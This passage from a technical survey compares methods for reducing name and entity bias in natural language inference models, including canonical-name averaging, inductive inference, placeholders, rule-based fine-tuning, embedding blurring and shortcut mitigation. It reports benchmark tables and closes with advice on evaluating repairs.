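| Best of 50 names for each pair | 90.0 | 86.9 | 86.6 |

The gap between the best and worst names shrank from ten points to about four. The best-case score fell, but this matters little because nobody can pick the best name for each pair without knowing the answers. The average for random names did not change, so RESEMBLE made BERT more consistent but not more accurate. The worst names also appear to be the ones that caused errors in BERT without RESEMBLE, so a new search against RESEMBLE might find worse ones. Gains were larger in coreference resolution, where using one canonical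 name raised the worst-case F1 from 60.9 to 68.3.

With one canonical name, RESEMBLE runs the model twice for each pair, and a second and third name bring almost no further benefit. A poorly chosen name can also do harm. BERT classified the Magner pair correctly with "Facebook" and incorrectly with "Microsoft", so averaging in the Microsoft version could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Pairs that name two different companies need two canonical names, or the replacement would erase the difference between the companies.

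### Choosing names that make the premise true

In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues instead leave attestation bias in place and choose names for which it tends to give the right answer. If a premise is true and entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis must also be true, so a model that judges only whether the hypothesis is true will be right about real entailments. If the premise does not entail the hypothesis, the hypothesis should be false for at least some names.

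The method has three steps, all of which use the language model itself:

1. **Typing.** The model labels the type of each entity, which settles what the predicate means. A medicine that kills a disease is a cure for it, but a person who kills an animal is not a cure for the animal.
2. **Transformation.** The model writes about ten new versions of the premise that it takes to be true, using other entities of the same types.
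3. **Prediction.** The model judges whether each new premise entails the matching hypothesis, and the program averages the probabilities.

The premise "Google owns YouTube" does not entail the hypothesis "Google bought YouTube", although the hypothesis is true. A biased model might give "entailed" a probability of 0.9. New versions could replace the names with Google and Gmail, Google and Chrome, and Microsoft and LinkedIn. The model might give the first two 0.1 and 0.2, because Google developed Gmail and Chrome itself, and the third 0.9, because Microsoft bought LinkedIn. The average of the three new versions is 0.4, which correctly favours "not entailed". The method would fail if the model suggested only pairs in which the first company had bought the second.

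The table gives normalised AUC (0 is random ranking) on Levy/Holt. The last two columns split the pairs by whether attestation bias leads to the right answer.

| Model and method | All pairs | Bias is right | Bias is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original names | 23.9 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5, type placeholders | 25.9 | 69.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5, one new premise | 31.2 | 53.7 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3.5, all new premises | 35.5 | 56.1 | 10.0 |
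| Llama 3 70B, original names | 36.7 | 81.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, type placeholders | 35.1 | 70.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, one new premise | 41.9 | 64.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, all new premises | 50.9 | 69.6 | 23.8 |

Overall scores rose by 12 and 14 points, and even one new premise helped. But GPT-3.5 still did only slightly better than random on examples where the bias leads to the wrong answer. Scores fell on examples where it leads to the right answer, partly because models can no longer get those answers by recognizing a well-known hypothesis.

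The method also made the models depend more on predicate frequency. With the original names, both models did better on pairs where the frequency rule gives the wrong answer. With the new premises, GPT-3.5's score on those pairs fell from 29.4 to 20.8, while its score on pairs where the rule is right rose from 20.6 to 40.7. Llama 3's score fell from 47.9 to 42.3 where the rule is wrong and rose from 33.3 to 52.0 where it is right. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's choice of popular entities may be responsible.

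Llama 3 used about 109 GPU-hours on 1,784 pairs, 100 of them to write the new premises. Asking one direct question per pair would have taken less than an hour at the same rate. The method also works only on premises short enough to rewrite as facts about other entities, which rules out most news paragraphs.

### Placeholders and the information they remove

Replacing every name with a placeholder takes fewer resources and prevents a model from recalling facts about the entities. It changed the overall scores in the table only slightly, by +2.0 points for GPT-3.5 and −1.5 for Llama 3. In the earlier experiments by McKenna and colleagues, it raised LLaMA-65B's scores slightly but lowered those of GPT-3.5 and PaLM.

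A placeholder also removes information that readers may legitimately use. Without the names, they cannot tell that an employee of the Bank of America works at a bank, or that someone born in Paris was born in France.

*A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023) studies relation extraction and reading comprehension, not NLI. Given the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", GPT-3.5 answered that Gates was Microsoft's founder, although in the sentence he is only a visitor. The researchers replaced both names with placeholders and told the model to assume that the first could be any of Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Steve Jobs, and that the second could be any of Google, Microsoft and Meta. GPT-3.5 then answered "visitor".

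GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 71.8 on relation extraction with these definitions and 37.9 without them. With the bare placeholders, the model gave no answers from memory, but it could no longer do the task well. It answered from memory more often when Gates and Microsoft held the same position in their lists of examples, apparently because it could match them up again.

In reading comprehension, defined placeholders beat the best of the other prompts by up to 20.5 percentage points. But the researchers built the test so that the text contradicted what the model was likely to remember. So the results do not show how much placeholders reduce accuracy on ordinary texts, where remembered facts are often right. The method also takes extra calls to a language model to find the names and suggest similar ones.

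### Fine-tuning on entailment rules with random names

Cheng and colleagues trained models to judge predicates regardless of the names that appear with them. Their training data came from news articles in which several sources described the same events. A parser extracted claims consisting of a predicate and two entities, and another program looked up the entities' types. They then scored pairs of predicates by how often they occurred with the same entities, assuming that such predicates describe the same event. This produced rules such as "if a person was assassinated in a location, the person died in that location". They made negative examples by replacing a predicate in a rule.

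Filling the rules with random names of the right types gives training pairs such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and "Steve Jobs died in London". The premise is false but the inference holds, so remembering facts about Jobs doesn't help. There were 5,500 positive and 5,500 negative examples. Nobody labelled them by hand, so they also depend on co-occurrence statistics, but for predicates rather than particular names.

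The table compares the original models with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt spell out the reasoning in steps, and with fine-tuning on the rules. The bias score is the percentage of attested hypotheses that a model accepts minus the percentage of other hypotheses it accepts, measured on pairs with random premises. Lower is better. The other columns give ordinary AUC, not the normalised version, so random ranking scores about 50 on Levy/Holt.

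| Model | Bias score | Levy/Holt, original | Levy/Holt, rare names | Levy/Holt, frequent names | SNLI, original | SNLI, nouns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 26.0 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 85.1 | 76.1 |
| with chain of thought | 15.1 | 65.7 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 85.3 | 69.7 |
| fine-tuned | 7.6 | 71.5 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 85.8 | 77.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.0 | 69.8 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 85.5 | 78.2 |
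| with chain of thought | 22.6 | 65.1 | 59.8 | 57.5 | 83.6 | 75.6 |
| fine-tuned | 13.0 | 72.8 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 | 66.9 | 61.8 | 59.1 | 87.5 | 78.3 |
| with chain of thought | 13.9 | 62.4 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| fine-tuned | 6.0 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 86.6 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.2 | 77.4 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 90.0 | 80.3 |
| with chain of thought | 16.0 | 76.5 | 70.7 | 67.3 | 89.0 | 80.1 |
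| fine-tuned | 8.3 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 89.9 | 83.3 |

Before training, each model scored between 8 and 10 points lower on Levy/Holt when the original names were replaced with frequent ones. After training, the drop was less than three points. Llama 3 70B is the clearest case, because its score with the original names hardly changed while its score with frequent names rose by seven points. The training seems to have made this model less dependent on names without making it better at the original task.

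Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the bias score of every model, but it also lowered AUC on every swapped dataset, by up to eight points. A model that answered at random would have a bias score of zero, so a lower score alone does not show that inference has improved. These results come from one prompt with four solved examples and mostly small models, so they may not apply to current models that learn step-by-step reasoning in training.

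The SNLI results provide little evidence about names, because the swapped version replaces ordinary nouns. Fine-tuning raised scores on this version by two or three points. Scores on the original SNLI changed by between −0.9 and +0.7 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised parts of SNLI, which would leave less room for improvement.

The gains on Levy/Holt may be larger partly because the training and test data are so similar. Both consist of short claims with two entities, and the researchers filled both with random names from the same 48 types. To check that the models had not just learned the format of the questions, the researchers also trained them on shuffled rules, such as "if someone was assassinated in a place, they were born there". AUC on Levy/Holt then fell to between 51 and 56, close to random. The content of the rules therefore matters, but shuffling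 also destroys any other pattern in the correct rules.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found such a pattern. In the rules that hold, the hypothesis's predicates are on average almost six times as frequent as the premise's. In the negative examples, they are less than a third as frequent. The researchers fine-tuned the same four models on these rules and divided Levy/Holt by whether the more frequent predicate points to the right answer:

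| Model | Frequency is right: before | Frequency is right: after | Frequency is wrong: before | Frequency is wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Nearly all the improvement is on pairs where the frequency rule works. For Llama 3 8B, the gap between the two kinds of pair grew from 12 points to 23. Fine-tuning on random names therefore seems to reduce one shortcut while strengthening another.

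Frequency is related to entailment, which often goes from a rarer, specific word to a more common, general one. A model that learned that specific words tend to entail general ones would therefore also do better on these pairs. But a model that had learned what the predicates mean should also have improved on the other pairs, and no model gained more than 1.6 points there. Cheng, Wang and Steedman did not divide the name-swapped pairs in this way, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on those also comes from frequency.

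The training takes fairly little compute. Extracting the rules took about 20 hours, and fine-tuning Llama 3 70B took 21 hours on four GPUs. More data helped, particularly for the larger model. With 2,000 examples, its bias score fell only from 19.2 to 18.6, but with 18,000 it fell to 5.8.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies of training examples, often changing the correct label. In *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference*, Yang, Hwang and So (2024) generate sentence pairs for each NLI label by editing words and whole sentences. They then use contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent pairs with different labels in clearly different ways internally, even when their wording is similar. They report better results on both general NLI data and counterfactually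 edited data.

Other results are less encouraging. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) cites three studies to support its view that the smallest possible edits often fail to make models robust, and reports that freer rewriting worked better for classifying the sentiment of reviews. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) cites a study of SNLI in which models trained on such edits generalised no better than models trained without them.

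Name swaps are a narrow kind of edit, so a model trained on thousands of them may learn how to treat names but nothing about word order or negation. Mistakes in the swaps also matter more in training than in a test, because the model learns from them. Ju and colleagues intend their altered passages as training data and set aside 79,275 items for this use.

### Blurring a name with similar names

Swapping in random names during training can discard useful information, such as whether a name belongs to a city or a country. Wang, Mo and colleagues try to keep this information and remove only what is specific to one entity. They start from a formula in causal inference:

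P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, E) × P(E), summed over all entities E

Here Y is the answer, X is the text and E is the entity. The formula averages the answer over entities, weighting each by how common it is in general, instead of using only the entity in the text. In the sentence about Building 99, "founder" would lose most of its probability once the average included thousands of people who founded nothing. RESEMBLE's average over a few canonical names is a rough version of this.

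Running a model with every possible entity would take far too long, so the method changes the model's input instead. A language model represents each token in a name as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each token, the method finds the three tokens with the closest embeddings. During training, it replaces the original embedding with a random mixture of these four. At test time, it uses the central point of the four. For example, Bill Gates might be mixed with Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos, so that the input still indicates a technology executive but no particular company.

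They compared this with masking the names and with random substitution. The relation extraction scores are F1 on TACRED and on a version of it with replaced names. The reading scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly on TriviaQA and on Yan and colleagues' version with names from databases.

| Training method | Relations, original names | Relations, new names | Reading, original names | Reading, new names |
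|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Names masked | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Random substitution | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Blurring with similar names | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

Masking almost removed the gap between original and new names in relation extraction, but only by lowering the score with the original names by ten points. Blurring gave the best scores with new names and lowered the scores with the original ones only slightly. Some loss with the original names is expected, since the names help to predict the answers in these datasets. Blurring needs access to a model's embeddings, so it can't be used on a commercial model available only through prompts. The researchers did not test it on NLI or paraphrases.

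### Methods that target shortcuts in general

A developer may not know which shortcuts a model uses. Several methods therefore look for training examples that are easy to get right with a shortcut, and reduce their influence. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, propose one called InterpoLL. They first train a very small model, which tends to rely on shortcuts, and treat the examples it gets wrong as those on which the shortcuts fail. Whenever the main model then trains on an easy example, the program mixes in the representation of a hard example with the same label:

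z = (1 − λ) × f(easy example) + λ × f(hard example)

The function f gives the model's internal representation of an example, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the easy example always has at least half the weight. Mixing dilutes features found only in the easy examples, such as high word overlap, but not features that both kinds of example share.

For BERT trained on MultiNLI, InterpoLL raised accuracy on HANS, which tests for word-overlap shortcuts, from 62.4% to 75.6%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.9% to 84.6%. For BERT trained on QQP, accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.8% to 56.9%, while accuracy on QQP fell from 90.2% to 89.8%. Training took five hours instead of four. If these PAWS pairs were made from Quora questions, about 69% are non-paraphrases, so always answering "different" would still be more accurate than the improved model. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to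 the training data had raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85.0%, so examples of a known problem can help much more than a general method.

Product of experts, a more established method, combines the main model's predictions with those of a biased model during training, so the main model learns less from examples the biased one already gets right. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a biased model that is given only the hypothesis. On SNLI, the main model's agreement with the biased model fell from 49.9% to 45.0% of answers, and its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%. Agreement should not fall to zero, because the biased model is often right.

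Neither paper tested name swaps. These methods could reduce a model's reliance on a link between a name and a label in the fine-tuning data if the link affects enough examples for the biased model to learn it. They are less likely to remove an association learned in pretraining that does not help predict the training labels.

### Building the invariance into the model

*Names Don't Matter* (2026) argues that neither extra data nor prompting can fully solve the problem, because a standard model learns a separate embedding for each token. It proposes an architecture in which renaming interchangeable symbols cannot change the result. Cheng and colleagues' results fit the first claim, since fine-tuning greatly reduced the effect of names but did not eliminate it.

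Such a guarantee suits variables in a program or logical formula, which have no meaning beyond their role. But names in ordinary text have meanings of their own, since "the city" can refer to New York but not to Florida. The architecture would also require training a new model, whereas the other methods work with existing ones.

### When invariance goes too far

Training a model to ignore harmless changes can also make it ignore changes that matter. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this on MultiNLI and QQP by replacing ordinary words. Replacing words with synonyms should leave the answer the same, while replacing one word with its opposite should usually change it. For each kind of edit, they measured how often a program could find a version that the model got wrong. The results for BERT on MultiNLI were:

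| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Fooled by synonyms | Fooled by an opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% |

SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training, gave the best protection against synonyms but made BERT more likely to miss a word with the opposite meaning. RoBERTa's failure rate on opposites also rose, from 55.9% to 67.2%. But A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training, reduced BERT's failures on synonyms without increasing its failures on opposites.

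The balanced method trains on both kinds of edit. It adds two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

α × d(original, synonym version) + β × max(0, m − d(original, opposite version))

Here d is the distance between two internal representations, and α and β set the weight of each term. The first term pulls the synonym version towards the original, and the second pushes the opposite version away until it is at least m from the original. Some of the measured failures on opposites are not real errors, because an opposite does not always change the answer, but this affects all four methods.

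The same risk applies to names. In both Cheng and colleagues' training data and Levy/Holt, the premise and hypothesis always contain the same two entities, so a model could do well in training and testing without checking whether the names match. It might then accept that "Anna was assassinated in London" entails "Clara died in London", and the reported scores would not show this error. Adding one-sided swaps to the training data, as in NER-CHANGED, would penalise it. In the balanced method, swaps in both texts could replace synonyms, and one-sided swaps and role swaps could replace opposites.

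### How to check a repair

The tester should run both kinds of swap before and after the repair. Suppose a model and two repaired versions of it gave these results on 100 pairs of each kind:

| | Failed when the name changed in both texts | Failed when the name changed in one text | Right on original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 12 | 35 | 91 |
| Repair A | 3 | 52 | 91 |
| Repair B | 7 | 21 | 90 |

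Repair B improves the model, while Repair A teaches it to ignore names. Repair A looks better if the only test is changing names in both texts. Repair B loses one original pair, but that difference is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size.

The names in the test should not appear in the training data, in a list of canonical names or among the examples that define a placeholder. It is best to divide the names into separate groups before training starts, and to hold back some predicates and sentence patterns as well. The test should also include a kind of name that the repair did not use, such as invented names if the training used real ones. Kang and colleagues tested two sets of pseudonyms, after removing 17 questions that depended on the names or had unresolved problems. Their specially trained model kept its accuracy with both sets, which makes it less likely that the result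 came from one lucky choice of names.

A repaired model may lose accuracy on the original data that came from a shortcut. To distinguish this loss from real damage, the tester can keep a set of pairs in which the name legitimately matters, such as "Anna was born in Paris" and "Anna was born in France". If accuracy falls on these pairs, the repair has removed useful knowledge.

If the report gives a worst-case score, the tester should repeat the search for the worst names on the repaired model, since the names that caused the most errors before the repair may not cause the most after it. The tester should also repeat the checks for other shortcuts. Dividing the pairs by predicate frequency, for example, requires no new data, and it revealed a weakness in both explicit inductive inference and fine-tuning on entailment rules that was not visible in their overall scores.
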